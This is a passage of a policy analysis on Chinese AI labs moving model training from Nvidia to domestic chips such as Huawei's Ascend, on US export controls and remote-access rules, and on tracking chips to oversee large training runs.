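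A more likely reason is DeepSeek's experience with R2, the model it failed to train on Ascend chips in 2025. The reported causes, according to Tom's Hardware, were unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in Huawei's CANN software. Moving inference to Ascend was much easier. 财联社's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) reports that Huawei's leadership decided on 28 January 2025 to quickly support DeepSeek's models on its cloud service, and that the first large deployment came around the Lunar New Year holiday that began the same week.

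财联社 also reported on 3 November 2026 that DeepSeek planned to pre-train V5 on Ascend chips, citing several people in the industry. Li identifies the chip as the Ascend 950 and the year as 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports the story in English but attributes it to 财联社's sister publication, so it isn't independent confirmation. This is a reported plan, and DeepSeek could go back to Nvidia if the first runs fail.

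Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to put 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. They would be equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, the same as Horinger today. They would also be half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so Huawei would struggle to deliver them quickly without delaying other customers' orders.

### Alibaba: a confirmed switch, with few details

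Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told financial analysts on 19 November 2026 that the Qwen team was already training its next-generation model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company. 第一财经's *吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥上训练下一代模型* (2026) and TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) both report the statement.

Wu didn't say whether T-Head's chips were doing all of the pre-training, part of it, or only a later stage. The model is presumably Qwen 4, which Alibaba said in September it was training. The chip is probably the Zhenwu M890, because T-Head's next one, the V900, won't reach mass production until 2027.

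Alibaba would also need the V900 for much larger runs. Wu called it the most powerful AI chip in China and said it was three times as fast as the M890, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026). It has 216 gigabytes of memory, 50% more than the larger version of Huawei's 950DT. Alibaba says the chip is designed to work in clusters of up to 500,000, but hasn't said that it will build one that large. Alibaba will also have to compete with Huawei for Chinese-made memory.

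It isn't clear what hardware Alibaba used for its current flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to Dunya News' *Alibaba plans AI model with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters* (2026). Wu presented training on T-Head chips as a step the company had taken with the next model. This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.8 Max mainly on other chips, most likely Nvidia's.

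### Zhipu: a very large site, probably far from full

In July 2026, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) finished building a "1GW-class" data centre that uses only Chinese chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Part of the centre was already running, and Zhipu plans to train its leading models there. The company also has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

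Horinger uses about 170 megawatts for 113,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about 665,000 Ascend chips, almost three-quarters of the number of 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Zhipu is very unlikely to have that many, and Cottier and Bye found that no Chinese site is much larger than Horinger. Both points suggest that the gigawatt is the power the site could eventually use. Even a partly filled site may well be enough to train a trillion-parameter model.

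### Moonshot and MiniMax: short of chips

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with substantial help from Nvidia chips outside China, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Parekh (2026), who summarises the article in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, writes that data centres abroad provided the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia hardware and were vital to training the model. As far as anyone has reported, Chinese chips contributed little to Kimi K3, which has more than a trillion parameters.

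Renting chips abroad was legal at the time. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes the more serious allegation that Moonshot improperly used export-controlled Nvidia hardware and copied capabilities from American models. The Information's account doesn't settle whether this is true, because a company can rent some chips legally and obtain others illegally.

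MiniMax's founder has named computing power as the main constraint on its M4 model, but he didn't say which chips the company had used or wanted.

| Lab and model | Training hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Mostly Nvidia | Reported |
| DeepSeek V5 | Huawei Ascend 950, in 2027 | Reported plan |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | Unknown, probably Nvidia | Inference from Alibaba's later statement |
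| Alibaba, next Qwen | T-Head chips, for at least part of the training | Confirmed by Alibaba |
| Zhipu, GLM-5.5 | Unknown | – |
| Zhipu, later models | Chinese chips at the new site | Reported plan |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Nvidia, largely in data centres abroad | Reported |
| MiniMax M4 | Unknown | – |

### Why a lab stays with Nvidia or leaves

The cost of a single run is a weaker reason to stay than it might seem. At 30% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 386,000 chip-days on Ascend 950DTs and 78,000 on Nvidia B300s. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 and $40,000. If a lab spreads the price of each chip over four years (1,461 days), the run costs

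386,000 × $20,000 / 1,461 ≈ $5.3 million on Huawei's chips, and

78,000 × $40,000 / 1,461 ≈ $2.1 million on Nvidia's.

If the Huawei cluster ran at only 15% utilisation, the training run would cost twice as much, $10.6 million. These figures exclude electricity, buildings, networks and all the experiments before the final run. Still, a company that can buy tens of thousands of accelerators can afford the difference. A lab that had to pay twice the normal price for smuggled B300s would lose most of the saving over Huawei chips.

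Engineering time is a much stronger reason, as Meituan's three years of preparation suggest. A lab that loses six months to faulty operators may release its model after its rivals have moved on to newer ones, and its best engineers will have spent that time on repairs instead of the model. Even with DeepSeek's Ascend tools, a long run can fail.

Nvidia has stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, which pushes labs toward Chinese ones. According to Parekh, the Chinese government has also been pressing companies to buy domestic hardware. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist.

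But a lab that wants to leave Nvidia may not be able to get enough Huawei chips either. Alibaba has an advantage because it designs its own. Wu said that as Alibaba adds capacity in 2027 and 2028, its pace of developing new models will become "more controllable", according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). DeepSeek has a close partnership with Huawei, which may give it priority for Huawei's chips. Smaller labs have neither advantage, and until November many could avoid the problem by renting Nvidia chips abroad.

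The new American rule on remote access has put that option in doubt. Parekh reports that data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Moonshot has already abandoned a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Training a successor the size of Kimi K3 on as much text as LongCat-2.0 was trained on would require about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster like Meituan's, running at the same speed, would take about eleven weeks, not counting the time Moonshot would need to get the chips and adapt its software to them.

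## Does this show that export controls have failed?

One successful training run can't settle the question, because supporters of the controls want different things from them. LongCat-2.0 shows that a Chinese lab can pre-train a very large model without Nvidia chips. It is much weaker evidence about whether the controls limit China's total computing power, which they still seem to do. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a better example of the controls' weakness, because Moonshot reportedly got around them by renting Nvidia chips abroad. Washington moved to close that route in November 2026. Meanwhile, the Chinese government has been keeping out Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to allow.

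### Huang's case against the controls

The best-known critic of the controls is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who has a commercial interest in the matter. In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero and that no policymaker could think this a good idea. Fortune (2025) reports that he also said about half the world's AI researchers are in China and argued that the US should want them to build on American technology. DeepSeek's work on tools for Ascend chips illustrates his concern, because it makes the chips of Nvidia's main Chinese rival more useful to other developers.

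Huang went further in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). According to notes on the interview in *YouTube Research* (2026), he argued that China has plenty of energy and empty data centres, so it can combine larger numbers of weaker 7-nanometre chips. He added that Anthropic had trained Mythos, one of its strongest models, on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing capacity that was abundant in China.

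Huang was right that Chinese engineers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, as Meituan and China Telecom have done. His claim of abundance is much less convincing, because MiniMax and DeepSeek have complained of a shortage and Huawei can't meet demand even in China.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complains that Huang makes conflicting arguments. Huang says that Nvidia's chips are far better, but also that China can manage with its own. He says that America is so far ahead that a few sales don't matter, but also that refusing to sell would give up a vital market. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, since a product can be better without being essential. But if Nvidia's chips are much better, selling them to Chinese labs would help those labs, which supporters of the controls want to prevent.

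Huang's position sounded different when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) still argued that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. But he also said that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Giving America more chips than other countries makes sense only if the number of chips matters.

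### Did the controls speed up the switch?

They probably did, but China would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway. In 2017, five years before the first broad controls on AI chips, a national plan named hardware as one of China's weak points in AI, as Blablová and Rahman note. Huawei had its first Ascend training chip on the market by 2019, but China lacked customers who would put up with the chip's problems. Meituan's team began adapting its software only nine months after the controls started.

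Chinese commentators make much the same argument as Huang. In Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), experts say that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. A state-run newspaper has reason to present the controls as self-defeating, but a lab that might lose access to Nvidia next year does have a reason to learn Ascend now, even if Ascend is worse.

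Nvidia has also lost revenue, though it is hard to say how much of the loss the controls caused. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne, and its forecast for the next quarter includes no such sales. By then Beijing was also restricting imports of the chips.

### Testing the claim that quantity matters

Supporters of the controls can accept that LongCat-2.0 exists and still say the policy works. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026), thinks the controls are holding Chinese AI back, and treats whether to keep them as a separate question. Blablová and Rahman made a more detailed forecast in July 2025, almost a year before Meituan's release. Their forecast and Huang's argument imply different outcomes on four points.

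Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese labs to be able to train on domestic chips, at extra cost, when they couldn't get Western ones. LongCat-2.0 is consistent with that, but they anticipated the size of its training run less well. They noted that Huawei's published runs had used only several thousand chips, whereas Meituan went on to use more than 50,000 devices. They also doubted that China's chip supply was sufficient for leading models. That doubt still stands, because the model was good but didn't lead in any major area.

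DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was reportedly trained mostly on Nvidia chips, took about as much computation as Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and came out two months earlier. Huawei had completed a training run with a similar amount of computation by April 2025. So domestic chips didn't leave Meituan far behind its Chinese rivals. Meituan was further behind the leading American labs, and that gap has since grown, but Chinese labs with Nvidia chips, such as DeepSeek, also trail them. This comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the controls and how much from differences in talent, data and money.

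The extra cost of the chips for one run of this size is probably a few million dollars, which is trivial for a company like Meituan. The three years of engineering were a much bigger burden, but Meituan has now done that work, and other labs can reuse some of the published software. The cost penalty that Blablová and Rahman described should therefore shrink with each run, unless labs also have to pay more for scarce chips.

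The number of training runs China can make on its own chips depends on the size of the model. Huawei's 2026 chip output would be enough for hundreds of runs like LongCat-2.0, so export controls can't prevent a determined Chinese company from training a model of that size. But that output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, so the controls are most effective against much larger training runs and very heavy use of finished models.

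A single success also gives policymakers no information about failed attempts, or about models that labs didn't try to build because they lacked chips. The controls have failed if they were meant to deny China any large model, but LongCat-2.0 is little evidence of failure if they were meant to keep China's total computing power well below America's.

### What would China have done without controls?

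Without the controls, China would almost certainly have bought far more American chips. In 2024, when the controls already barred Nvidia's best products from China, Nvidia legally delivered about a million weaker chips there, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, according to estimates that Blablová and Rahman cite.

Licence applications are a more recent measure of demand. By 11 May 2026, Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868. These figures come from a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

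The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so each can count as roughly one H100-equivalent. The chips in the applications would then equal

3,400,000 / 880,000 ≈ 3.9

times Huawei's expected output for 2026. By coincidence, the approved chips alone are worth about as much as everything Huawei will make this year. Applications exaggerate demand, since a supplier may ask for more than it expects to sell and a buyer may order extra in case of a shortage. Even if real demand was only half as large, China would have had far more computing power with free access to Nvidia.

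Fewer labs would then have used Ascend chips for training. Meituan might never have spent three years working on operators that Nvidia customers get from a library. Huawei would have had fewer demanding users to find faults in its products, and Nvidia would have kept more of the market. This is the strongest part of Huang's argument.

But Huawei's chips might also have been better. Without any American restrictions, Huawei could have kept ordering dies from TSMC and buying the latest memory from South Korea. It would have had less need for smaller dies, older lithography or a stockpile of old memory. China would therefore have had more Nvidia chips and a stronger Huawei design, though perhaps one with fewer customers. Washington could in principle have allowed sales of finished chips to China while still restricting the means to make them, reducing demand for Ascends while keeping them difficult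 to produce.

### Tools and memory

That possibility is one reason to think that controls on chipmaking tools and memory matter more than controls on finished chips. A ban on selling chips loses force once the buyer has another supplier, but controls on tools and memory limit how much that supplier can make. Blablová and Rahman rank manufacturing first among China's bottlenecks, ahead of software, and attribute much of the problem to American controls on equipment.

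The Ascend 910C fits this view, because Huawei got many of the chip's dies through a front company and relied on a stockpile for its memory. Training runs on the 910C are therefore stronger evidence of gaps and delays in the controls than of what Chinese factories can produce.

The effect of the controls will be clearer in 2027, when the foreign stockpiles should be nearly gone. If Huawei's output of training chips stalls, the controls on memory will have had a large effect. If CXMT expands as quickly as SemiAnalysis expects and Huawei's production grows with it, the controls will have delayed China by a few years.

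Tool controls have their own drawbacks. They need help from the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies lose sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. Tool controls also give China an incentive to replace foreign equipment, the same one Huang describes for chips. But China is likely to take much longer to replace ASML's most advanced machines than to replace Nvidia's software.

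### American rules in December 2026

The United States still forbids sales of its best chips to China and considers applications to sell the H200 there case by case. The biggest recent change is the remote-access rule of 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule should stop companies from getting around restrictions on physical chips by renting them in other countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

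The rule applies when a data centre provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as

989 × 16 = 15,824 units,

and the threshold is equal to about 760 H100s. If one lab rented all of them and got 30% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it would need about 17 months to pre-train a model like LongCat-2.0. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two connected sites. Smaller rentals would still be useful for inference and experiments.

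The Bureau has also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It has given chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip. This should make it harder to repeat the Sophgo arrangement, through which Huawei obtained dies from TSMC.

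Officials disagree about whether this is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the proper restrictions were now in place. The Senate Banking Committee wants more. At the hearing on 3 December, its chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and said this door "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

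Huang had resigned in November under scrutiny for his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but he was soon back in the job. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that he now accepts that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) adds that he still maintains Nvidia complied with the rules. Smuggling weakens the controls and means that estimates of China's computing power could be too low.

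Scott endorsed three bills the same day. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes the endorsement as a significant step towards including them in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on the latest one in early December.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
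|---|---|---|
| US licensing of the H200 | Allows sales to China case by case | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| US remote-access rule | Requires a licence for chips that data centres will use to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| AI Overwatch Act | Would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block other licences | Proposed for the defence bill |
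| Chip Security Act | Would require a way to check whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination | Proposed for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Would restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking tools and give allies 150 days to match US rules | Proposed for the defence bill |
| Chinese import approval for the H200 | Requires companies to apply for permission to buy | In force, with large-scale imports on hold |

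Negotiators have already softened the MATCH Act. Faisal reports that it would now require toolmakers such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned the work. In July, Beijing objected to all three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

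Nvidia has also tightened its own terms. It has told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### China's own limits on Nvidia chips

For much of 2026 Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s but received hardly any. In July the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

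Beijing was loosening its own limits around then. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance could apply to buy H200s if they specified how many they needed and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the government wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training capacity without giving up on self-sufficiency. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to James (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

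AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November. At 30% utilisation, 10,000 H200s could pre-train a model like LongCat-2.0 in about 39 days, roughly as long as Meituan took with 50,000 devices. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could provide about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026.

American controls are not the only limit on China's computing power. Beijing has recently restricted the H200 more tightly than Washington has. It seems to have accepted a shortage now to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. Washington's ban is still the main legal barrier to China buying the Blackwell chips that American labs use.

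### Tracking chips to oversee AI

Some proposals for AI governance would use chips to monitor or limit the largest training runs, wherever they take place. Software is easy to copy and hide, but a very large run needs thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies make. A regulator that knows where those chips are can list the companies that could carry out such a run, and could then require them to report their largest runs or apply for permission.

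The United States is already developing some of the tools needed to track chips and their users, although their main purpose is to stop smuggling. Under the November rule, overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggled chips, and plans to require many foreign companies that rent out its chips to use it.

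The Chip Security Act would add checks on location. One method is to send a chip a signal and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that replies after t seconds can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow reply proves nothing, because the delay may come from the network.

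*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out two weaknesses in the version that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits instead of location checks, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. The department would also have up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection about predictable inspections is sound.

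None of these measures covers Ascend chips in China. An American register of Nvidia chips would omit the cluster that China Telecom used for Xing4.1-Preview. For now, a register would still cover most of the world's AI computing power, because Huawei's output is much smaller than Nvidia's. But a few big clusters could make a limit on large training runs ineffective. Huawei's Horinger site alone could complete a run several times the size of LongCat-2.0's. Any worldwide limit would therefore need China's participation, or at least some way to observe Chinese data centres.

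The usual reply is that Chinese production is also concentrated, mainly in Huawei and its suppliers SMIC and CXMT. The Chinese government could track domestic chips by regulating a handful of companies, several of which already depend on its support. If Beijing agreed to a limit, the records needed to check compliance would be fairly easy to collect.

However, concentration helps foreign governments only if Beijing shares those records or lets inspectors in. Satellite images can show roughly how much power a site like Horinger uses, but not whether it is training a model or running inference. Production may also become less concentrated as Alibaba, Baidu and others expand their own chip programs.

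The foreign tools in Chinese chip factories give the US and its allies some influence over how many chips China can make. Using that influence to restrict supply may make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate on oversight, and it gives Chinese companies another reason to develop their own tools. If they succeed, foreign governments will lose one of their few ways to limit large training runs in China without its consent.
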